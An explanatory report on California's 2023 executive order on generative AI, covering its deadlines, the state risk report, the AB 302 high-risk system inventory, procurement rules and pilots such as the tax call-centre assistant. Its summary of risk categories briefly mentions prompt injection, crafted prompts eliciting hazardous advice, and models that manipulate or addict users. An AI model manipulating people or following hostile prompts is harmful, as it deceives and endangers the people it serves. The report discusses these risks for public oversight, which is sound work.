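# California's 2023 executive order on generative AI: what it required, what was delivered, and how it shaped the state's stance on frontier AI bills

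## What the order required and what appeared by each deadline

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on generative artificial intelligence on 6 September 2023. Generative AI (GenAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce new text, images, audio, video or code based on what they learned in training. Newsom told state agencies to study the technology, write rules for buying and using it, set up safe environments for testing it, train their staff, and assess how it might threaten the state's energy system. Most of these instructions had deadlines, the first 60 days after the signing and the last in January 2025.

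When Newsom signed the order, ChatGPT was less than a year old, and Microsoft, Google and Meta were rushing to put similar tools into their products, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom wants to shape AI's future. Can California lead the way?* Newsom had been wary of regulating early. In May 2023 he told a Los Angeles conference that "the biggest mistake" politicians can make is to assert themselves "without first seeking to understand". An order to study the technology fits that view. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had invited the heads of the big AI companies to a forum the week after the order. In *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California*, the California Governor's Office promised a year of work with the Legislature on policy recommendations. Jim Steyer, who runs the child-safety group Common Sense Media, told the Los Angeles Times that real guardrails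 would have to come through legislation.

### Whom the order bound

The executive order applied only to the part of government that the governor runs. The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) assigns its broadest duties to agencies and departments "subject to my authority", which leaves out much of the public sector. The State of California's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, a chapter of its administrative manual, places colleges, universities and bodies under constitutional officers, such as the attorney general, outside the executive branch.

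The order also creates no rights "enforceable at law or in equity" against the state. A resident could not sue under it if an AI tool mishandled their benefits claim, and a union could not sue under it over a late report. Enforcement was up to Newsom and the officials who answered to him. The order imposed no duties on private developers, so a company training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) could ignore it unless it wanted to sell to the state.

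The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) led the work. The Department of Technology (CDT) is the state's central IT department, the Department of General Services handles purchasing, and the Department of Human Resources (CalHR) handles training. The smaller Office of Data and Innovation did much of the research. The infrastructure analysis went to two centres inside the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

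The verbs in the order matter for anyone checking up on these agencies. In some places they "shall issue", "shall perform" or "shall establish", which are duties to produce something. In others they "shall consider". Newsom told departments to consider buying GenAI where it could improve services, and to consider pilots, which are limited trials of a tool in a controlled setting before any decision to adopt it. He told agency lawyers to consider what the technology might mean for the rules their agencies administer. A department that thought about a pilot for an afternoon and dropped the idea had complied in full. (If it went ahead, a firmer duty applied: it had to measure the effect on Californians' access to services and on employees' work.)

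Whether California carried out the order depends on whether the responsible agency published each product on time, whether the product contained what Newsom had asked for, and whether it changed what agencies do. Publication dates are easy to check, but a change in how a department buys software may leave no public trace.

### Due dates and delivery dates

Most of the order's due dates name only a month, so "by January 2024" could mean before January began or before it ended. Officials used the later reading in the State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023), where they expected to complete the January guidelines during January. The gaps below therefore run from the last day of the month, the reading most favorable to the state.

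| Instruction | Due date | Date of appearance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on benefits and risks | 60 days (5 November 2023) | 21 November 2023 | 16 days |
| Inventory of high-risk uses, for CDT | 60 days (5 November 2023) | No public record of results by that date | Unknown |
| Guidelines for procurement, use and training | January 2024 | 21 March 2024, as interim guidance | 50 days |
| Analysis of threats to energy infrastructure | March 2024 | No public record | Unknown |
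| Sandboxes for testing | March 2024 | No dated announcement | Unknown |
| Pilots (duty to consider) | July 2024 | Solicitations January 2024, contracts May 2024 | None |
| Guidelines on vulnerable communities | July 2024 | 20 December 2024 | 142 days |
| Staff training | July 2024 | July 2024; leaders' modules planned for August | None for the first courses |
| Summit with Berkeley and Stanford | 2024 | 29 May 2024 | None |
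| Updated project approval, procurement and contract terms | January 2025 | 20 February 2025 | 20 days |
| Workforce criteria and guidelines | 1 January 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 181 days |
| Review by agency lawyers (duty to consider) | No date | No public record | Not measurable |

The 16-day delay for the first report is the least certain figure here. Newsom gave the agencies 60 days to draft a report to him, and he may well have had a draft by the 5 November deadline. The public got the report on 21 November, day 76, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California examines benefits, risks of using artificial intelligence in state government* (2023).

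The cover of the procurement guidelines says only "March 2024". The California Government Operations Agency's *California releases GenAI guidelines* (2024) gives the day as 21 March, and the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024) gives the same date for the first disclosure rule taking effect. In the guidelines, the State of California (2024) described them as interim and promised a final policy in 2025. That policy took effect on 20 February 2025, according to both the California Department of General Services' *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2025) and the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025). Departments then had until 20 March to comply in full. The delay was 50 days if measured to the interim guidelines, which seems fairer than the nearly thirteen months to the final policy, because Newsom had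 asked for "general guidelines" and expected revisions.

Some of the delays affected later work, because Newsom had designed the instructions to build on one another. The January 2025 contract terms were supposed to draw on feedback from both earlier sets of guidelines. On the original timetable, departments would have had about six months with the guidelines on vulnerable communities before the new terms were due. The California Government Operations Agency released those guidelines on 20 December 2024, according to the date on its *California releases Guidelines for Evaluating Impacts of Generative AI* (2024). That left two months before the new terms took force.

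The lack of a public record of the infrastructure analysis doesn't show that it wasn't done. The analysis is missing from the five publications on the State of California's *Reports* page and from the milestones on the California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* page. Newsom also left it out when he listed the results of his 2023 order in the preamble to a new one, the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). But he had asked for a classified briefing, with public recommendations only "where appropriate", so Cal OES could have done everything he asked without publishing anything.

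There is at least indirect evidence for the sandboxes (state-approved computing environments, separate from live systems, in which trials run). In May 2024 the state signed up five vendors to test GenAI through small trials, according to the State of California's *Latest news* page. By February 2025 the administrative manual required every such trial to run in a CDT-approved sandbox. That rule would make little sense without a working sandbox, but it does not show that one was ready by March 2024.

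The order set no deadline for the lawyers' review and required no product from it, so the absence of a published result proves very little. California later put the duty into statute. *Government Code section 11549.65* requires agency lawyers to consider GenAI's effect on regulatory issues and recommend updates if appropriate, but it omits the order's instruction to evaluate the matter "periodically."

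The state clearly met the order's requirement for a summit, which had to discuss GenAI's effects on California and its workforce but did not have to publish findings. More than 100 people met at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco on 29 May 2024, according to *Governor Newsom Convenes GenAI Leaders for Landmark Summit* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Newsom moderated a conversation between Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, and Fei-Fei Li, HAI's co-director. He asked whether 2024 might bring the last free and fair election. Courthouse News reported that Chayes thought it possible and that Li agreed the threat to democracy was real.

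The status of the university partnership behind the summit is less clear. Newsom had only directed his agencies to "pursue" one, but within a week of the signing The Daily Californian's *Newsom issues AI executive order in partnership with CDSS, HAI* (2023) described it as formal.

### Training for state employees

Training was the most substantial product delivered on time, though it barely met its deadline. On 31 July 2024, CalHR's *California launches GenAI training for state employees* (2024) announced courses for general staff, business leaders and technical experts. Amy Tong, the GovOps secretary, told Government Technology that academics, unions, companies and community groups had all wanted the workforce educated about the technology.

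The State of California's *Building a GenAI-Ready State Workforce* (2024) describes the training. CalHR built the general course with InnovateUS, a nonprofit training group, at no cost to the state. The course aims to teach employees what GenAI is, what its risks are and how to reduce them, and how to spot possible uses. Employee organisations saw the outline and tested the course before release, the kind of consultation Newsom had asked for. The leaders' course adds material on choosing projects, data quality, skills and ethics. CDT bought technical training in security, data analytics, engineering and project management from a range of vendors.

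CalHR scheduled the leaders' modules for August, a month after the deadline, although the state's own advice in March and again in July was to train executives first. The delay probably did little harm, because leaders could start with the general course, which their own modules build on.

The state also offered analysts a certificate, Foundations of GenAI, which CalHR said it had assembled from existing state training. Its five courses are Completed Staff Work, Critical Thinking Tools, Data Strategies, GenAI for Public Professionals, and Human Centered Design for Public Professionals. Only one has GenAI in its title, and the first two also count towards an existing analyst certificate.

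The general training was optional. Any state employee could enrol with a supervisor's approval, which the state still requires for the general course of about two and a half hours. Newsom had told the agencies only to "make available" such training, so an optional course satisfies that instruction. But his separate instruction on procurement guidelines referred to "required trainings", and the state's record on those is less consistent. The March 2024 guidelines listed executive and procurement training as mandatory. In February 2025 CDT summarised its new policy as requiring staff to complete the training relevant to their roles. The policy's text in the manual is looser. Departments must make employees take "any mandatory training", but they need only "consider" requiring a foundational course before they deploy a GenAI tool.

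Purchasing is the clear exception. Since 29 March 2024 the state has offered a course on recognising GenAI purchases, whether intentional (a department sets out to buy a GenAI product) or incidental (it buys something else that turns out to contain GenAI). By June 2026 each department's designated purchasing contacts had to complete the course.

### Criteria for judging the effect on jobs

The July 2024 document left most of the planning to departments. CalHR and its partners advised them to draw up training plans for program staff and to train technical and security staff at the same time, so that both groups would be ready before a pilot. The Office of Data and Innovation spent two months studying job requirements and internships, then named seven roles needed for GenAI work, from analyst to data scientist, with tables of the knowledge and skills for each level of seniority.

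Newsom had also asked for criteria to evaluate GenAI's impact on the state workforce and guidelines for supporting employees, both by 1 January 2025. The State of California's *Supporting a GenAI-ready State Workforce* (2025) appeared six months late. CalHR and its partners had merged the two requests after finding an "almost complete overlap" between them. For the criteria, they borrowed a federal Office of Personnel Management framework that divides an organisation into strategic planning, talent management, performance culture and evaluation. Leaders are to ask how far a GenAI deployment has affected each of these areas.

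Each heading is followed by suggestions, such as updating duty statements and training plans, surveying employees, adopting a coaching model or running an organisational assessment. They are sensible, though most would apply equally to other new software, such as a payroll system. Nothing in them would let the state compare one department with another. There is no required measure of jobs, workload or skills lost, no threshold at which a department should stop, and no duty to send results to CalHR. A conscientious manager could use the questions, but it is hard to see how anyone could combine the answers to show GenAI's effect on the state workforce.

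The 2025 document does draw a lesson from the state's early trials, which showed a need for permanent product teams with a separate lead for user research. Research by the Office of Data and Innovation also pointed to a need for more expertise in trust and safety. A year after the general course launched, CalHR and its partners wrote that all employees "would benefit" from it. They did not make it mandatory or report how the first year had gone, even though CalHR had built surveys into the courses to measure what people knew before and after.

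In March 2026 Newsom ordered his agencies to expand training within 120 days. The California Department of Technology's *Comprehensive GenAI Training Guide* (2026) followed in June. It sorts the courses into four tiers (all employees, practitioners, purchasing and project staff, executives) and schedules the department's first GenAI boot camp for October 2026. Neither the guide nor the workforce documents of July 2024 and July 2025 include enrolment or completion figures, so they don't show what share of state employees took the courses.

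## The November 2023 risk report and the search for high-risk uses

Newsom first ordered a report on what GenAI could do for the state and what could go wrong. The nonprofit news site CalMatters (2024) reported that Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, later compared the order's products to a book. The risk report was the foreword, and the guidelines on marginalized communities would be among the chapters. The comparison is fair, because the State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* sorts uses and risks into categories and leaves most of the decisions to later documents.

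### How the report sorts uses and risks

The agencies grouped the promising uses under six headings: summarising and classifying material, tailoring services to different groups, translating and reformatting public information, writing and explaining software code, finding patterns in large datasets, and reducing environmental costs. They gave two examples under each. For software, they suggested converting old state programs from COBOL, a mainframe-era language, into modern languages.

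Some of the examples may not need GenAI. Early in the report, the agencies gave fraud detection as an example of conventional AI, but a few pages later they listed detecting fraud in health claims and tax filings as a use for GenAI. They saw GenAI's advantage as its ability to find patterns without hand-coded rules or labelled training data, but they did not compare the two approaches on a state task.

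The state agencies based their list of risks on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. Its seven categories are validity and reliability, safety, accountability and transparency, security and resiliency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. The state agencies added an eighth for effects on workers.

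Within each category, the report labels every risk as shared, amplified or new, a scheme adapted from IBM. A shared risk is about as serious with GenAI as with older AI. An amplified risk is an old one that GenAI makes worse, for example by making misuse easier or spreading harm faster. A new risk comes from GenAI's ability to produce convincing text, images, audio and video. These labels could help a department that already has controls for older software. Data breaches are a shared risk, so existing rules may cover much of the problem, while prompt injection (using a model's input to make it do undesirable things) is new and needs a new kind of test.

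But the labels measure novelty, not danger. In the Safety category the agencies found no shared risks and three amplified ones: misuse in critical systems such as those for housing, jobs or health care, use in tasks where precision is paramount, and personalised social media content that could harm mental health or polarise politics. They marked five risks as new:

- prompts crafted to make a model recommend something hazardous
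- harmful misinformation, including material for cyberattacks or harassment
- help for bad actors in designing, making or acquiring chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- violent, profane, racist or sexist output that nobody intended
- models that exploit human psychology to manipulate people or addict them to a platform

The report therefore puts profanity and weapons of mass destruction in the same category. Its main advice for the whole category is to check whether a GenAI tool is necessary and beneficial compared with the status quo. That is sensible advice for a department choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't address the risk of a stranger using a private company's model to design a pathogen, and the agencies proposed no specific measure against that. Their appendix cites a paper on whether language models could widen access to dual-use biotechnology (research with both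 peaceful and harmful applications), but they did not describe its findings or estimate how likely such misuse was.

### Three levels of oversight

The report also includes a table of oversight measures for the state's own GenAI systems. For low-risk systems, the agencies thought standard monitoring and light evaluation would be enough, covering how many staff use the tool, what they think of it, how much time it saves and how good its output is. For moderate-risk systems, they wanted systematic monitoring and short internal studies comparing work done with and without the tool.

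Departments should do much more for high-risk systems. Before deployment, they should assess the system and "red-team" it (have testers deliberately try to make it fail) to find problems with fairness, privacy, security, performance and safety. They should also ask whether the tool is needed. After deployment, they should watch for new security holes, changes in performance and unequal effects, collect community feedback, and give people a way to appeal decisions. Elsewhere in the report, the agencies called a human reviewer "critical" wherever GenAI supports a decision on benefits eligibility.

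All of this was advice, and the agencies introduced the table as "initial considerations". They did not define low or moderate risk. For high risk, they used the definition in Assembly Bill 302 (AB 302), a state law from the month before: a system that assists or replaces human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice. They did not sort their own examples into the three levels, so a department planning one of the uses they suggested, such as a chatbot to explain benefits eligibility, would have had to work out the risk level itself.

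### The report against the order's wording

The State of California's *Executive order* (2023) listed the subjects the report had to cover, and the agencies touched on all of them. They wrote several pages about bad actors and poorly guarded government systems. For democratic processes, they described deepfakes of candidates and large numbers of fake public comments on proposed rules. They wrote less about the economy, citing a Goldman Sachs warning that GenAI could affect 300 million jobs worldwide and briefly discussing displaced workers and market concentration. They discussed legal processes mainly in terms of uncertainty over who is liable for harmful output.

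The report is weakest on high-risk uses, which Newsom had stressed, such as consequential decisions about access to essential goods and services. The agencies wrote two pages on identifying such uses of GenAI but named none, existing or planned, in California government. Newsom had also asked for the "most significant" beneficial uses, but the agencies did not rank the six groups or estimate what any of them would save. They presented the risk categories "in no particular order or weight" and did not say how likely the risks were.

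The agencies based the report on a survey of published work and consultation with academics, companies, community groups and other governments. The appendix cites the White House's AI Bill of Rights, guidelines from cities such as San José and Boston, the EU's AI Act and academic papers. The agencies had 60 days to draft the report and no pilots were running yet, so they could hardly have measured how GenAI performed in state work. But they could have ranked the uses, which would have given departments somewhere to start.

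Newsom also wanted the agencies to assess the report regularly for necessary updates, and they promised to do so. As of July 2026, the state's list of reports under the order had only the November 2023 edition. Officials may have reviewed it privately and decided against a new one, which the order would allow. An amended version of SB 896, the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act*, also included a duty to update the report.

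### Guidelines on vulnerable communities

The December 2024 guidelines address part of the unfinished work. Newsom had said they must inform "whether and how" a department deploys a GenAI tool. *California Unveils Guidelines to Address AI's Impact on Marginalized Communities* (Werner, 2025) reports that they include an equity evaluation for departments to complete before buying a tool. Staff assess how the tool could help or harm different groups, particularly people underrepresented in public datasets or overrepresented in criminal justice or welfare records.

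A checklist covers fairness, accountability, transparency and human oversight. A reference table explains common biases, such as automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily). The guidelines also urge departments to involve affected communities through surveys, small group discussions and trusted local networks, starting before a project begins and continuing until staff have worked the feedback into the design.

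California's *How to procure a GenAI tool for your team* lists the equity assessment as the first task under "Research and refine", ahead of market research and the formal risk assessment. It is less clear whether the state's binding rules require one. The February 2025 version of the purchasing section in the state's administrative manual requires a risk assessment and a privacy assessment by name but not an equity assessment, although it also refers departments to a separate contracting manual. Werner mentions no finding that would force a department to drop a purchase.

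The state also seems to have neglected one page of its guidance. In July 2026, the State of California's *Evaluating use cases*, which explains how departments should judge a proposed use, still had a note that the guidelines would be added "once available", though they had been available for nineteen months.

### The order's unpublished inventory

To find high-risk uses of GenAI, Newsom's order required each department under his authority to appoint a senior manager. The manager had 60 days to list the department's current high-risk uses and report them to CDT, and then had to keep the list up to date.

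CDT has not released the inventory. When CalMatters (2025) asked for a copy, Vitaliy Panych, the state's chief information security officer, called sharing it an unnecessary security risk. The order did not require publication, but the refusal means nobody outside government can tell how many systems the inventory contains, if any. It is hard to see why the whole list must stay secret, since CDT later published the names, purposes and data categories of eight high-risk systems under AB 302, along with summaries of how agencies protect them.

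By February 2025 the reporting duty was looser. Under the manual, departments must still maintain the inventory, but they submit it to CDT only "upon request". However, before awarding a contract, a state body must complete a GenAI risk assessment and send it to CDT, whatever the risk level, unless the purchase is exempt. CDT should therefore know about new high-risk purchases even if it never asks for an inventory. The public is unlikely to see these assessments, because the form, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), is marked "Confidential and Exempt".

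### The public inventory under AB 302

Newsom signed AB 302 five weeks after the order. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) requires CDT to compile an inventory of every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose, and to report to the Legislature each year until 2029. The law covers systems based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics as well as GenAI. It also applies to bodies that the governor doesn't control, such as California State University (CSU), though not to the courts or the University of California.

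The law is narrower than the order in one respect, because it covers only systems that issue "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. A chatbot that explains benefit rules at length could mislead people badly and still fall outside the definition. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the survey told agencies that high-risk decision systems and high-risk GenAI are defined differently, so a GenAI risk assessment does not excuse them from responding. It told anyone who needed help interpreting the law to ask their own lawyers.

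In the first survey, the California Department of Technology contacted 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). CalMatters pointed to two obvious candidates. The corrections department used COMPAS, a tool that scores prisoners, and in 2020 the Employment Development Department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after Thomson Reuters software scored their claims for fraud. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

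Porat told CalMatters that his department did not know which algorithms agencies were using and relied on them to report accurately. CalMatters also found three analyses in which legislative staff estimated that assessing similar state systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat said he could not fully explain the contradiction and suggested that agencies might be considering future systems. That does not fully resolve it, because AB 302 also covers proposed systems.

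The California Department of Technology (CDT) published the second report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, in June 2026. CDT surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than before, mainly because CSU now answered as one body instead of campus by campus. It received 175 surveys and excused the other seven agencies, mostly because another agency's response covered them. Four agencies reported eight systems in total.

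| Agency | System | Purpose | Status | Generative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | COMPAS | Scores prisoners' needs to guide rehabilitation plans | In use | No |
| Corrections | California Static Risk Assessment | Predicts felony arrest within three years of release to parole | In use | No |
| Corrections | Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Recommends responses to parole violations, and whether to end parole | In use | No |
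| CSU | Proctorio | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | In use | No |
| CSU | Turnitin AI writing detection | Estimates whether GenAI wrote a student's work | In use | No |
| EDD | Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Scores unemployment claims for fraud risk | In use | No |
| Cannabis Control | Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Checks whether packaging might attract children | In development | Yes |
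| CSU | Customised GPT | Screened job applicants for minimum qualifications | Discontinued | Yes |

CDT attributed the longer list to a more thorough evaluation of agencies' responses, including meetings to question them about their systems, according to *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters story republished by KPBS. I don't think this can be the whole explanation. CDT said it interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system, so those meetings could not have uncovered one at an agency that had answered "no". Corrections and EDD must have changed their answers for some other reason, perhaps because of the supplemental survey that CDT opened after the deadline. The first report's count of zero was wrong, since the legal definition had not changed and Corrections had used COMPAS for at least a decade.

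Six agencies withdrew seven systems they had first reported. CDT agreed with each withdrawal, and most seem correct under the law's wording. Finance's tool for analysing bills and Caltrans' two traffic research tools, which came out of the state's GenAI pilots, do not make decisions about individual people. The state's stem cell agency had listed cybersecurity software. The Department of Rehabilitation's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge. The department said the system used only compilations of data, which the law excludes, but did not say what the modelling was for.

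Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law criticized the first report in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026). They said they asked for the data behind the report and received one spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency. They also named two systems still missing from the list in 2026. One is an assessment tool that they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts risk among patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes. If their descriptions are right, both seem to belong on the list.

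They also argued that transparency laws of this kind are bound to fail because they accept automated decisions and then build a bureaucracy around them. Their complaint about verification is convincing, because CDT does not check a "no" and an agency that gives a false one faces no penalty. But the law has produced some disclosure. In 2025, EDD refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud algorithm. A year later, a public report listed EDD's Thomson Reuters system and described the data it uses and how claimants can contest a decision.

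The inventory is much less informative about GenAI. It lists very little, and none of the six systems in use is generative. KPBS noted that several GenAI projects were missing, including Poppy, an assistant for state employees, and CSU's contract for ChatGPT. Leaving them out could be correct, because tools that mainly draft or explain text may well fall outside AB 302. The separate inventory dedicated to GenAI is secret.

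The cannabis tool is a rare case where a department's practice can be compared with the November 2023 report's advice. The tool uses an OpenAI model to check product images against the state's packaging rules. The department compared the model's answers with inspectors' answers on hundreds of images, tested the tool's security, and completed a GenAI risk assessment that CDT reviewed. It plans quarterly checks for errors and declining performance, and businesses can ask staff to review a result. These measures cover much of what the report recommended for high-risk systems, but the department described the accuracy results only as "very comparable", without giving an error rate, and its entry mentions no community feedback.

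CSU's recruitment tool had far fewer safeguards, with only human review listed. One campus began developing the tool in spring 2025 to help decide which job applicants met the minimum qualifications, and CSU stopped the work that October without giving a reason in the inventory. CDT's guidance for the survey uses a GenAI system that ranks job applications as a worked example of high risk. But CSU is outside the governor's authority, so the order's own inventory would not have covered the tool.

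## How the state buys and tests generative AI

California's March 2024 purchasing rules cover intentional and incidental purchases of generative AI. They apply to services and telecommunications as well as software, so they also cover a consultant's use of a chatbot to write a study for the state.

### From business need to contract

Even departments with no interest in GenAI had to prepare for incidental purchases. California's guidelines required each department to put an executive, usually the chief information officer (CIO), in charge of monitoring GenAI. Executives and purchasing staff had to attend training, and each department had to review every year whether employees understood the acceptable-use rules.

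A department that wants GenAI must begin with a business need and research the market before choosing a product. It must also involve the employees who would use the tool and test it on properly prepared data before it goes live. In a plain-language toolkit accompanying the guidelines, the state also told departments to explain why GenAI would suit the problem better than conventional AI or ordinary data analysis.

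The next step is the solicitation, the document that invites vendors to bid. GenAI purchases always require a written solicitation, so the state can't use quicker buying methods that skip this step. Every state solicitation, regardless of product or amount, must include a clause telling bidders to disclose any GenAI in what they offer, including GenAI from subcontractors. Bidders with GenAI to disclose fill in a fact sheet. Under the clause, failure to disclose "will result in disqualification" and may void the contract. Elsewhere in the toolkit, the penalty is less strict, and a bid without the fact sheet "may be deemed nonresponsive".

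The department's CIO then assesses the risk. Since July 2024, the CIO has completed a standard form to rate the purchase as low, moderate or high risk based on the tool, the data behind it and the planned use. For a moderate or high rating, the department must write a plan for managing the risk and consult CDT before it releases a solicitation or signs a contract. CDT can then require special contract terms, which nobody may change without approval from CDT or the Department of General Services. Until July 2024, every GenAI purchase had to go through CDT, but after that departments could make low-risk purchases without consulting it.

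After signing the contract, the department records the purchase in the state's financial system, with a description that starts with "GenAI". It also assigns someone with GenAI training to help the contract manager check the tool's output for errors and bias. An amendment that adds GenAI, changes the risk level or modifies the underlying technology has to go back to CDT, but a routine amendment for more time or money does not.

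### Where GenAI can slip past the rules

This procedure depends on vendors being candid and departments rating risk correctly. A vendor may not know what its subcontractor uses, or may choose not to disclose it. The buyer's main defence is staff who can recognise the kinds of work that often involve GenAI, such as chatbots and document summaries, which the guidelines list in a table. A department that wrongly rated a tool as low risk also missed the consultation in which CDT might have corrected the rating. Outsiders can't check the vendors' disclosures or the departments' ratings, because the fact sheets and risk forms are confidential.

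GenAI that arrives through a software update is harder to catch. The state acknowledged in its March 2024 guidelines that departments were already seeing GenAI appear in tools they used. But the disclosure clause is part of the solicitation, and an update to a program bought in 2022 needs no solicitation and may not need a payment or an amendment. A department that finds GenAI in a contract without having agreed to it must consult CDT, but this depends on the department noticing it. The toolkit included no procedure for existing contracts and left that to a later revision.

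The February 2025 update addressed the low-risk gap, at least on paper. CDT now also receives the assessments for low-risk purchases, unless they are exempt, so it can see ratings it disagrees with. Along with the sandbox rule and the looser inventory duty, the update introduced new contract terms. The state had planned to develop these by testing its special terms on purchases during 2024.

### The tax department's call centre

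The best-documented purchase is a generative AI assistant for call-centre staff at the Department of Tax and Fee Administration, which runs more than 40 tax and fee programmes. In 2022–23 its call centre answered over 660,000 calls, 17,000 emails and 127,000 chat messages, according to the State of California's *Call center productivity project*. Agents search for answers across many guides, manuals and web pages, or ask a more experienced colleague while the caller waits. At peak filing times, the department moves another 280 employees from their usual work to help.

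The state used a purchasing method from 2019 called a Request for Innovative Ideas. A department publishes a problem instead of a specification, companies propose solutions, and the best proposals go to a trial for which the state pays $1. The tax department chose SymSoft Solutions and Ignyte Group for trials in 2024 (Hollingsworth, 2025, *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI*, Tax Notes).

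SymSoft's $1 agreement with the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration, *Agreement 2023-4207* (2024), set fairly demanding terms. The company had to run the tool in CDT's cloud, block sensitive data from prompts, monitor answers for factual accuracy, demonstrate progress weekly and deliver a final report. The tax department wanted shorter calls, shorter waits and fewer abandoned calls, particularly at peak times. The agreement limited testing in CDT's cloud to six months, so the "10 months" officials later gave for the pilot probably include preparation and reporting.

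Newsom announced a full agreement on 29 April 2025. The tool uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to search more than 16,000 pages of reference material. *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (Governor of California, 2025) says the pilot cut the time needed for an average inquiry, but gives no figure.

That September, Thor Dunn, who runs the call centre, said initial analysis showed a saving of 1.5% of agents' time on calls. He called that a major improvement, and the department estimated that it could answer over 10,000 more calls a year. Both figures come from *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes*, a Sacramento Bee story that appeared in Government Technology.

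The 1.5% gain is small, equal to nine seconds on a ten-minute call. Across the centre's roughly 120 agents, it saves less than the work of two people, while call volumes rise by more than half at peak times. The department hopes to end the reassignment of 280 staff, but a tool that saves this little can't replace them. The one-year contract cost up to $444,600, or about $44 for each extra call if the estimate of 10,000 holds. The tool may be worth more than that if it makes answers more accurate or if agents get faster with practice.

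The accuracy results are not encouraging. According to a December 2024 report on the trial, which Hollingsworth obtained, the accuracy of answers from SymSoft's tool fell by 6% in the first phase and rose by 4% in the second. Her article doesn't give the starting accuracy. If the second change is measured from the end of the first phase, the tool finished slightly less accurate than it began. Almost all the testers thought it should be at least as accurate as a human, and many wanted it to be nearly perfect.

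Newer agents would benefit most from the tool, but the testers also worried that they would not notice when an answer was wrong or incomplete. CalMatters had raised the same issue before the trial, and a department spokesperson replied that agents know the basic programmes and can ask someone more experienced. But the department wanted the tool partly because agents were spending so much time doing that.

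A mistake could cost a taxpayer money, because the department excuses people from tax and penalties if they relied on incorrect written advice from it, but not if the advice was spoken. Officials told Hollingsworth that agents would check the tool's answers and pass them on only verbally. However, Newsom had announced the tool for live chat as well as the telephone, and chat messages seem to be a form of writing. Victoria Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the project an "extremely high-risk use case". Pete Sepp of the National Taxpayers Union said the department's response left taxpayers with the same options as before, such as seeking a written opinion, which can take a long time.

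The department has kept some safeguards. The tool transcribes the call, removes personal information, identifies the question, finds relevant material and drafts an answer that cites its source. Agents decide whether to use the draft, and they don't have to use the tool at all. The tool went live on 22 August 2025, and roughly a quarter of agents began using it then.

Newsom's 2023 order required departments to measure how a pilot affected Californians' access to services and employees' work. Only two measurements have come out, the 1.5% saving and the accuracy results, both through journalists. There seem to be no public figures for agents' workload or stress, or for waiting times and abandoned calls, which the department had set out to reduce.

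### What the employees' union thought

SEIU Local 1000, the union that represents the tax department's staff, first appeared as a supporter in Newsom's April 2025 announcement, where its chief negotiator called for strong safeguards and a real voice for workers. Five months later its president, Anica Walls, told the Sacramento Bee that the union had met the department about the call-centre tool but had not been involved as much as she wanted. She said that by the time the state notifies the union of a change, "it's a little too late", and she worried that managers would expect more output from each worker.

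GovOps said it was surprised. Its spokesman, Roy Kennedy, said unions had been involved "from the earliest point" and had met officials more than a dozen times about the executive order. Walls gave no specific examples of exclusion. Both accounts could still be true, since meetings about the order in general may not have given call-centre agents any say in the design of their own tool.

### The other trials

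Newsday reported that the first round of trials involved the tax department, the transportation department (Caltrans), Public Health, and Health and Human Services. Caltrans ran two projects, and both led to full contracts in April 2025. In one, Accenture uses OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud to analyse traffic and predict bottlenecks. In the other, Deloitte uses Google's Gemini to find places where cyclists and pedestrians are at risk. The three April contracts cost $3.9 million in total, including about $3.5 million for the two Caltrans projects. Newsom's announcement covered what the Caltrans tools had analysed, but not whether their findings were better than those from the department's existing methods.

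The two health projects apparently went no further. Health and Human Services was looking at faster translation for the 20% of Californians with limited English. The State of California's *Generative AI projects*, an undated list, describes the agency as still "investigating" the idea. It does not mention the other project, on health facility inspections, which seems to have been Public Health's. Newsom included neither project in his April 2025 announcement, nor in March 2026, when the State of California published his new executive order with a list of pilots that had followed from the first one. Dropping a weak pilot would be a good use of a $1 trial, but the state has not said what it learned from these two, so other departments can't benefit.

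In late 2024 the state opened a second round, again with $1 tests. The State of California's *California advances GenAI projects to streamline state work* describes three problems:

- The housing department wanted to track local housing plans more quickly.
- The Employment Development Department wanted better recession forecasts for workforce planning.
- The Department of Finance wanted summaries to help its staff analyse bills.

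Forecasting is an odd choice, since the state wanted to refine statistical models and conventional methods for that are well established. Officials expected to finish the round by summer 2025. The bill-analysis project produced a tool, which Finance reported for the 2026 inventory of high-risk systems before withdrawing it. The outcome of the other two projects is unclear.

### Poppy, the state's own assistant

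Far more state employees have access to GenAI through Poppy, a chat assistant that CDT built for them. It offers models from several companies through one state-run site and searches official California websites by default. Staff use it to draft letters, summarise policies, write code and fill out forms.

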